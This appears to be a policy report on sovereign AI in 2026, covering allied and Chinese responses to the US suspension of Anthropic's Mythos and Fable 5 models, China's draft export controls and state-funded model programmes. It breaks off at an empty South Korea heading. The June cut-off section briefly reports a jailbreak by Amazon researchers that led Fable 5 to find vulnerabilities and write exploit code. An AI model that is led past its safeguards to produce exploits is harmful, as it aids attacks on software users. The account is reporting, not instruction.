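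## What did allied governments do when access to Claude Mythos was restricted and then cut off?

Anyone could download R1, so no government needed DeepSeek's permission to use it. Permission became the main issue with Claude Mythos, first through Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 and then through the American order in June. Allied politicians issued many warnings about depending on American AI, but there was little sign of new money. Britain's £1.1 billion plan came out four days before the cut-off, so it was not a response to it.

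### Who could use Mythos Preview

Besides the old OpenBSD bug, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many products use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let someone with an ordinary user account take over the machine. Attackers could exploit such flaws too, so Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to find them first. It offered the members of Project Glasswing up to $100 million of free use of the model.

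All eleven named launch partners were American, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Other countries still benefited, because a French hospital that runs Linux can install the same fixes as an American one. But foreign governments could not use the model on their own software, such as a national tax system. Kerry (2026) writes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats complained to him about the exclusion of non-American participants.

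Britain was in a better position than most because its AI Security Institute could test the model. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary on 28 April, Kendall (2026) said the institute had verified Anthropic's claims about finding new flaws. She promised Britain would share its testing methods with other countries' institutes in July. The test helped ministers judge how worried to be, but it did not give British banks or power companies access to the model. Organisations outside the United States mostly had to wait for the expansion of 2 June, and Anthropic decided whom to admit.

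### The June cut-off

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to more than 15 countries. President Trump issues an order on voluntary government review of advanced models, which rules out compulsory licensing |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users |
| 12 June | At 5.21 pm Washington time Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter, and it disables both models worldwide |
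| 26 June | A second letter allows Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for Anthropic's own foreign employees |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter of 12 June did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government issued the directive after learning of their report.

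The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who called this the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and transfers of model weights, but foreigners who used American software over the internet had not generally counted as receiving an export.

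The letter covered even foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But an online service usually knows a customer's payment details and rough location, and neither reveals citizenship. Companies also build Claude into their own products, whose users Anthropic may never deal with directly. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have satisfied the order, which took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and kept its older models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, suggests that AI companies consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

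Americans got access back first. The group approved on 26 June consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign members. The next day it announced that both models were back, but did not say whether the foreign members had access again. In October it began moving all Glasswing members into a broader programme, which has three levels of access and is open to applications from qualifying security professionals.

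Anthropic also had to make changes. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give the American government early access to future models that matter for national security, to provide computing power and staff for official tests, and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks. None of these commitments gives allied governments a right to advance notice of another shutdown.

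### The American case for the order

Only Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos-level hacking skills from the public, and Anthropic had said in April that those skills were too dangerous for general release. An official who hears within three days of a launch that someone has bypassed the safeguards cannot immediately know how much the bypass unlocks. The official can switch the model back on later, but might not be able to undo the damage from a successful attack on a power grid. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that one member of the House of Lords defended Washington along these lines on 16 June, arguing that the Americans had found security flaws and used the law available to them without any hidden agenda.

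A general worry about hacking is a more plausible motive for the U.S. restrictions than a grudge against Anthropic, although the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in March after a dispute over military use of its models. The administration also put pressure on Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that, at the administration's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had approved.

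The jailbreak now looks minor. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre found the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. A pause of a few days while officials checked the report is therefore easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks. The restriction on foreigners also suited the available law better than the danger, since a criminal in the United States could have used the same prompts.

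Anthropic objected to the lack of a transparent legal process, but did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every such jailbreak.

### What allies said, and what they had already planned

On 14 June the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* mentions no Canadian spending tied to the remark. President Emmanuel Macron warned about models that might be switched off overnight, but his warning included no programme. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call".

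Many of the strongest reactions came from people who controlled no budget. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former French prime minister, a French presidential candidate and several legislators. The most concrete proposal came from Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who wanted the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

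The European Commission presented a large programme, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the cut-off cannot have caused it. The release of Mythos Preview probably did not cause it either, because the model had been public for only eight weeks, which is very little time to draft two major laws. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. One of its two main bills is meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The €422 billion is not new public money, since the Commission had not yet settled how to finance it.

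The cut-off could still change the bills before they become law, as ChatGPT could have changed the AI Act. Under the Commission's proposal, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had watered it down under American pressure. If the final law sets a much higher share, the June cut-off will be a likely reason.

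India's own programme, the IndiaAI Mission of 2024, is older still. In February 2026, when sovereign AI was a major topic at the New Delhi summit, India also moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips. The shutdown came months later, so neither decision can be a response to it.

### Britain's £1.1 billion

SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" and places it after a warning that members of Parliament issued in July. That order makes the money look like an answer to the cut-off. The figures, though, match those of the AI Hardware Plan, which the government published on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 was launched. (A supercomputer for Edinburgh, also priced at £750 million, is a separate project.)

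| Component | £ million | How much is new |
|---|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, including £400 million for chips | 750 | At most 650; ministers had already announced 100 for chips |
| Investment in a fund for hardware companies | Up to 150 | A stake taken by the state-owned British Business Bank, not a grant |
| Innovation programme and a laboratory for testing chips | 120 | 120 |
| Skills | 80 | 45 |
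| Research on hardware security | 18 | 18 |

The components add up to £1,118 million, so the headline figure seems to include the bank's stake. The smaller programmes contain £183 million of new spending, but it is unclear whether the £750 million for the supercomputer is also new. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*, published in 2025, had already pledged more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, the network of public computers that the new machine will join. *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the government's press release for the hardware plan, called the £750 million new but did not say whether it came on top of that pledge. New public spending, excluding the bank's stake, is therefore between £183 million and £833 million.

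The June order accounts for none of the money. Mythos Preview is a more plausible influence, because Kendall announced the coming plan in a speech three weeks after Anthropic revealed the model. She mentioned Mythos in that speech, but in a passage about working with allies on security. She argued for British chips on the grounds that the world market would reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s and that Britain could win 5% of it. Her foreword to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) cites dependence on foreign technology and rivalry between states, and names neither Anthropic nor Mythos. The model may have made it easier to win support for the plan, but nothing in these documents suggests that it led to the funding.

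Mythos had a clearer place in cybersecurity policy. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), given in April, the minister cited the model as an example of how fast the threat was changing and promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer. Officials must already have been working on that plan.

After the shutdown, Parliament pressed for more. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a briefing to members in July, one day before the Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that without a realistic plan the country risked being "cut off at the whim of its partners", according to Computer Weekly. The government changed that summer, and the department behind the hardware plan ceased to exist.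 In October the government's own science advisers were still urging it to develop an AI sovereignty plan (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*), so they evidently did not regard the £1.1 billion as one.

### GPS and Galileo

Allies have faced this kind of dependence before. The American military built GPS and for years deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000, but the United States could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

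European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, two years after the United States restored full GPS accuracy for civilians. The return of Fable 5 may likewise do little to reassure allies, who now know that Washington can cut them off. In one respect they have more reason to worry than Galileo's planners did, because this time the service stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski add that promises of access are even less credible for AI, since the companies that own the models also answer to shareholders and creditors.

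The comparison does not hold for what independence would require. Navigation satellites do one job that hardly changes, so a second system stays useful for decades. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after its approval. An AI programme that took as long would match a model that everyone else had long since abandoned, and Europe would have to keep paying to stay level.

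On the other hand, partial insurance is much cheaper for AI than for satellite systems, because a government can download an open-weight model and run it whatever Washington or Beijing later decides. That model would be weaker than the best closed ones. In July the British and American testing institutes jointly assessed China's Kimi K3, which completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. China could also stop its companies from releasing later models openly. For most allies, a stock of downloaded models and the computers to run them is a more realistic goal than building a European or Canadian equivalent of Mythos.

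### Did the order weaken demand for American AI?

One aim of Trump's AI Action Plan was to export American AI. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, argues that the order badly damaged this strategy by treating allies as adversaries. He compares it with the reaction that year to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Foreign customers looked for alternatives, Germany's chancellor called for a "European internet", and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

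The Snowden case is less alarming for American companies than Kerry suggests. Thirteen years later, the EU still depends on foreign suppliers for about 70% of its cloud computing, according to figures from European institutions that Nolan cites. Distrust changed European law considerably but did not make Europe self-sufficient. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects something similar for AI. He told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

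These were all forecasts from the first three weeks, and none is based on sales figures. The most likely early effect is that customers keep a second supplier ready, which is roughly what Carney recommended. A second American supplier would protect them if one company failed or raised its prices, but would help much less against another order from the US government, which in the same month was also deciding who could have OpenAI's newest model.

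## How has Beijing responded to Claude Mythos?

China never had access to Claude Mythos, unlike some of America's allies, which had just begun to use the model when they lost it. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, left Chinese companies out of Project Glasswing, and reportedly refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing's most visible responses came in the autumn, when it agreed with Washington to hold regular talks about advanced AI and, in October, proposed export controls on 23 Chinese AI technologies, including some used for hacking. The proposal would still let Chinese companies give their models away.

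### How Chinese commentators and officials read Mythos

Few Chinese commentators doubted Anthropic's claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a set of translated reactions from April, describes the mood as grudging respect. That respect is a little surprising, because some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports chip controls and often warns about AI in the hands of dictatorships.

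Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC expected Chinese security companies to fall further behind in finding unknown flaws. They also expected Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies to stay exposed for longer, because these run much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. The first prediction has held up well, since the November study of firms with and without the model found a large gap in the flaws they removed. The second is only partly right, because Chinese users of open-source software can install the published fixes too. Lack of access to Mythos matters more for software that only Chinese organisations use.

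A security researcher told X.PIN, a Chinese consumer technology outlet, that if Anthropic's report was true, half the people in the profession should jump into a river. The researcher admitted to exaggerating, but still expected the model to let unskilled people carry out attacks that had once taken experts months. The researcher therefore thought Anthropic was right to let large companies check their own systems first.

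Other commentators saw a commercial motive in Anthropic's warnings. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that shared its values, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that the company's warnings, including those about Mythos, supported its brand while it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June, three days before publishing a report that called for a way to slow or pause frontier research. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but Anthropic could profit from warning about a real danger, and Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed that Mythos could find new flaws.

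Founder Park also warned Chinese developers that if American companies stop selling their best models to the public, developers who are behind can no longer distil them, or even watch how they solve problems. Withholding the models also gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own, and leaves them customers who cannot buy the American ones. In June Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year.

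Chinese officials said little in public. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which summarises a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, they feared that the United States could use Mythos as a cyber weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China even ordinary use of it. Their fear is understandable, since NATO was among the organisations Anthropic admitted to Glasswing in June, according to Fudan University.

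### What Beijing gains and risks from open models

A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would be awkward for Beijing, because China benefits from giving models away. In August, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Their developers hope free models will attract users, who will then pay for cloud services and support. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, since customers at home pay little for anything except video generation.

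Open models also help China's diplomacy. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Its members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. The next day Xi Jinping gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He praised open source and promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

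But attackers could use a published model against Chinese networks. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor notes that many Chinese state-owned companies have notoriously poor cybersecurity. Another, Jordan, points out that the gains from openness are diffuse, mostly goodwill abroad and trouble for American competitors. The harm would fall on a security apparatus that does not want to hand out hacking tools. Keeping such a model secret would also give that apparatus a weapon.

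Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance development and security, though some observers took Xi's praise of openness as a sign that he had settled the matter. Openness was the first of four "views" in Xi's speech, and the second was that AI must stay secure and controllable. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and the 2023 rules on generative AI give the two equal emphasis.

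Jordan also doubts that the speech will bind Xi. He compares it with the 2017 World Economic Forum address in which Xi promised a counterweight to American tariffs, shortly before China began using trade to punish its neighbours. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, thinks the commitment to openness is older and more serious. She argues that American sanctions from 2018 onwards persuaded Chinese leaders to make key technologies at home while keeping links to researchers and customers abroad. She considers a blanket ban on open models unlikely.

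### From private meetings to a draft catalogue

On 7 July Reuters reported that officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, according to three unnamed people cited in China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). In summarising the Reuters story, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) links the talks to concern about Mythos.

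Four days after Xi's speech, the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was still consulting companies about model controls, as Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) notes. The ministry was considering limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreigners use the models online, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* stressed that officials had not decided anything. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

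The heads of Chinese laboratories, however, said at the conference that the government had not pressured them to close their weights. They described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as commercial. Graylin offers three explanations for the conflicting accounts: the laboratories did not yet know about the planned restriction, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restriction was narrower than a general move to closed models. The first is hard to believe of Alibaba and Z.ai, which had reportedly been in the meetings.

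The third explanation looks best given what followed. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Exporters may not send "prohibited" technologies abroad and need a licence for "restricted" ones. The main provisions for AI come from the commerce ministry's published answers and later commentary in state media.

| What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
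|---|---|
| Answers from a model that foreigners use through a website, an app or a programming interface | No control |
| Weights or code that a developer publishes | Automatic licence if the technology is restricted |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | No control |
| A restricted model that a company runs on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model installed on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
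| AI techniques for finding software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| AI techniques for generating and altering malicious code | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "core" national data | Prohibited |

The draft is therefore much milder than the July reports suggested. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) finds little sign that ordinary users abroad will lose access.

*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, lists some of the numerical thresholds for the controls: more than 10^26 operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. Sensitive data brings a model under the controls whatever its size. The training threshold matches the one in the Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights.

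Only a temporary duty to register took effect on 16 October, although some headlines, including *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), suggested that the restrictions were already in force. A company must now tell the ministry before it transfers a listed technology abroad or licenses it for foreign use, and must judge for itself whether the technology is on the list. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can carry on commercially "as usual".

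The account exists partly to give such assurances, but the speed of the two registrations supports this one. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still allowing open AI releases while making clear that it can stop them. Because companies already need a licence, even though it is granted automatically, officials could later make approval discretionary without creating a new procedure. Registration also lets them see in advance what companies plan to send abroad.

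It is unclear how the draft would classify a general-purpose model with Mythos's abilities. Such a model could write malicious code, which might bring it under the prohibition, but its developer could also ask for the automatic licence that open releases receive. Liu Hongmei, a Beijing lawyer who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies cannot export a prohibited technology but can apply to export a restricted one. The model's classification would therefore decide whether anyone abroad could download it. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had announced no final rules by early December.

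### Did Mythos cause the export controls?

According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials started work on the draft in the first half of 2026. Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview on 7 April, so they could have begun before or after that date. The commerce ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Xinhua repeats the ministry's description of the latest revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country.

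Much of the draft has nothing to do with hacking. Of its 40 new entries, 12 concern solar power and five biotechnology, and some of the 23 on AI cover chip design. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say China once relied on imported technology but now exports it too, so it has more to protect. Beijing had also been trying to keep AI companies in Chinese hands. A government office blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

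The entries on malicious code and software vulnerabilities cover the abilities that made Mythos famous. The ministry named no foreign model, but the first reason it gave for controlling AI was that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure, the military and government systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could add to cyberattacks. On the attribution test, Mythos probably explains these entries and some of the urgency in the summer, but the rest of the catalogue would probably look similar without it. The controls cost the state almost nothing, so the question about new money does not apply.

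### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July, four ChinaTalk writers considered what Beijing would do when a Chinese company built its own Mythos. They imagined that Z.ai had done so with a fictional model called GLM 6.

- Open release: Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Security specialists discover a few days later how dangerous it is. Beijing lets it spread, but examines the hacking abilities of later models before their release.
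- Staged access: ministries and important state companies, such as the electricity company State Grid, use the model first to repair their own systems. Trusted companies follow after some months. The public eventually receives a weakened version.
- State secrecy: regulators demand to see every new model first and keep this one for the government, which uses it to hack other countries. The public gets a weakened version and hears only rumours of the real one.

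| Writer | Open release | Staged access | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

The largest disagreement is over whether China could build a model in secret. Zhang thinks people underestimate this possibility, because China built its first nuclear weapons in secret and hid whole industrial towns in its remote west. She thinks a model would be easier to hide, since nobody outside the government has a confident estimate of how much AI compute China has. She mainly doubts that the government could staff the project secretly, because China has few top AI researchers, they all know one another, and many have worked abroad. Jordan believes Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce technological breakthroughs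 by itself. Lily adds that private companies have done well enough on their own to make officials doubt the value of taking them over.

Aqib raised his estimate for open release after Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published Kimi K3 in July without any visible official scrutiny. DeepSeek and MiniMax kept releasing open models up to October, which supported his estimate. But Beijing introduced registration before a dangerous model had appeared, whereas his scenario had it doing so afterwards. There has been no public sign of a Chinese equivalent of Glasswing.

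This is weak evidence about the scenarios, which begin only once a Chinese model matches Mythos. Kimi K3 fell well short of the best closed models in the July hacking tests, and in October AsiaOne still described Chinese companies as trying to develop their own versions of Mythos. Secrecy is even harder to check, and Zhang notes that outsiders will not find out if her scenario comes true.

Staged access would require someone to test models before release and the authority to make developers wait. China's internet regulator has that authority over chatbots, but has used it mainly to control their output. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese institution for evaluating frontier models. He finds little public evidence that the lab can demand access to other developers' models before release, and it also develops its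 own. Jordan's 65% estimate therefore depends on officials setting up a new procedure quickly, or on developers volunteering, as Anthropic did.

### The talks with Washington

According to ChinaTalk, AI guardrails came up when Xi met President Trump in May, about five weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. In June, Zhou Haibing, a vice-minister at China's planning agency, said the country would explore cooperation on AI oversight.

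At the Shanghai conference, Graylin found people willing to cooperate but doubtful that the United States would keep its promises. Several, unprompted, supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers at one session wanted the United States and China to agree on shared terms for AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Their precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while they were adversaries. Graylin advises American negotiators to concentrate on criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, because Chinese regulators focus less on the risk that people lose control of it.

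Relations were tense before Xi's visit to the United States in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctioning AI developers found to have stolen intellectual property, and China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in reply. According to The Next Web, Chinese officials wanted the preparatory AI talks to be friendly but were also drafting penalties for American AI companies in case Washington acted first. These penalties would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China.

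After the September summit, the US government announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others.

| Meeting in 2026 | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May | The leaders raised AI guardrails | Press accounts, with no agreement reported |
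| September | A dialogue and an incident channel | American announcement; Reuters later reported that the two countries had set them up |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account |
| November | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks |

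Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports the first two November statements. The Chinese one conceded nothing new, since Xi had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, and the commerce ministry used nearly the same words in October to justify its export controls. Bessent's statement would be the most important of the three if both governments stood by it, because their earlier agreement on human control covered only nuclear weapons. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find it in any written statement released after the talks.

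Mythos gave Beijing a new reason to want these talks, but Beijing also had others. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent were already lobbying for this and would want it regardless of Mythos.

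## What have state-funded catch-up programmes produced?

Few governments can bargain with Washington over frontier AI as Beijing can. Many have instead funded catch-up programmes, which aim to narrow the gap with a foreign leader. So far these have produced many data centres running on American chips, and a few dozen language models that do some jobs well but are far behind the best American and Chinese ones. South Korea has made one of the most determined attempts to do better. Its first effort, a contest between companies, is well short of its target, and in 2026 the government decided to start a second effort with much more money.

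### What the CNAS index counts

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public list of these programmes called the Sovereign AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* says a project qualifies if a government explicitly ties it to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data. Purely private data centres don't qualify, however large. The index also omits the United States and China, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a piece by one of the index's authors in the newsletter consensusdrift.

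The April 2026 edition had 139 projects. The August edition has 184, in 67 countries. Of these, 59% are infrastructure (such as data centres and supercomputers), 32% are models and 9% are data collections.

The money is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. Ten governments account for roughly 90% of the investment that CNAS could find, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Two in five countries on the list have a single project.

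Many of these projects also depend on American companies. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds its own data centre can do without Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, but it still needs Nvidia's chips and the US government's permission to import them. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the two editions, though some of these projects may have partners that have not been disclosed.

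The investment totals mix promises with spending. CNAS adds together roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because governments' own documents often don't separate them. Its entry for Abu Dhabi's government cloud lists a budget of $3.54 billion and a little over 4,000 Nvidia processors. That is almost $900,000 per processor, about three times what South Korea plans to pay for a newer type, so the budget presumably covers much more than computers. A count of projects gives the Abu Dhabi cloud the same weight as a $4.2 million computing grant at the University of Cape Town.

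CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 41 new projects of all kinds in the first half of 2026, down from a record 51 in the previous six months. The boom began before Mythos, since governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview, than in all of 2024. The data end in June 2026, when Washington cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so they cannot show whether the cut-off led to new programmes.

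### Buying computers

A government that wants AI under its own control can buy compute, adapt a foreign open-weight model or train a model from scratch. Buying compute is the most popular choice; four-fifths of new projects in early 2026 involved infrastructure. It is also the quickest, because suppliers sell complete systems to anyone with the money and an export licence.

The UAE has spent most freely. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that it has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, though this includes investments abroad, which may add no computing capacity at home. It has also agreed with the United States on a data-centre campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

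The UAE's own models have had mixed results. A state research institute released Falcon, a family of open-weight models, one of which briefly led a well-known ranking of open models in 2023. Emirati developers have since also built on Alibaba's Qwen. The country has gained a lot of computing power and close ties with Washington, but it still depends on foreigners almost as much as before.

Japan gives much of its catch-up funding to domestic companies. In April 2024 its economy ministry promised five of them up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) towards AI computing. That November the prime minister promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. That total includes chip factories and financial guarantees, so it doesn't show how much Japan will spend on AI itself. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's aim as a selective fallback, with enough domestic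 models and computers to carry on if foreign supplies fail. No Japanese model has reached the frontier.

The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, largely from private investors. It is meant to start four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI processors each. The European Commission announced it in February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. But the EU had already picked its first, much smaller "AI factories" in December 2024, so R1 can explain at most the scale of the plan.

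Even if the EU builds all five gigafactories, they will together have fewer processors than Colossus 2, the American data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has now. Woodward and Rogoyski put Colossus 2 at about 550,000 processors. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. One of the EU's smaller sites, for health research in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, has a budget of $97 million, and CNAS lists it as in development.

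### Adapting a foreign model

Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training one. A developer downloads the weights and continues the training on local material, such as newspapers, laws and conversations in the national language. The compute required grows in proportion to the amount of text, so a team that adds 50 billion tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion needs about one three-hundredth of the original compute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adaptation costs less than $10 million per model.

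CNAS could identify which foreign model 25 such projects started from. Fourteen used Meta's Llama, and others used models from Mistral or Google. Few projects used Chinese models before 2025, but by mid-2026 projects in six countries had done so. Five of these countries, including Egypt, Thailand and Singapore, had used Qwen, while Kazakhstan had built its national model with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

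The team behind SEA-LION, Singapore's Southeast Asian language models, trained the first small ones from scratch. It then switched to adapting foreign models, using American and Chinese ones in turn. Each time a foreign company published a new model, the team got better results for the same effort. But it cannot make those companies keep publishing, and the weights it already has will become outdated.

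### Training from scratch

More governments are nevertheless paying for models that use no foreign weights. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and attributes the growth to fear that foreign suppliers could cut off access. All of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3.

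Switzerland's Apertus is one of the larger models from a state-funded programme. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, and its bigger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer that also serves many other kinds of research, so the cost of the model alone is hard to determine.

The canton of Ticino gave Apertus further training to translate confidential documents, and the resulting model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS. Officials can run it without sending the documents to a foreign company, but they could also run Llama Scout on their own computers. A fairer test of the Swiss investment would be to give a foreign open model the same extra training and compare their translations.

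### South Korea's contest

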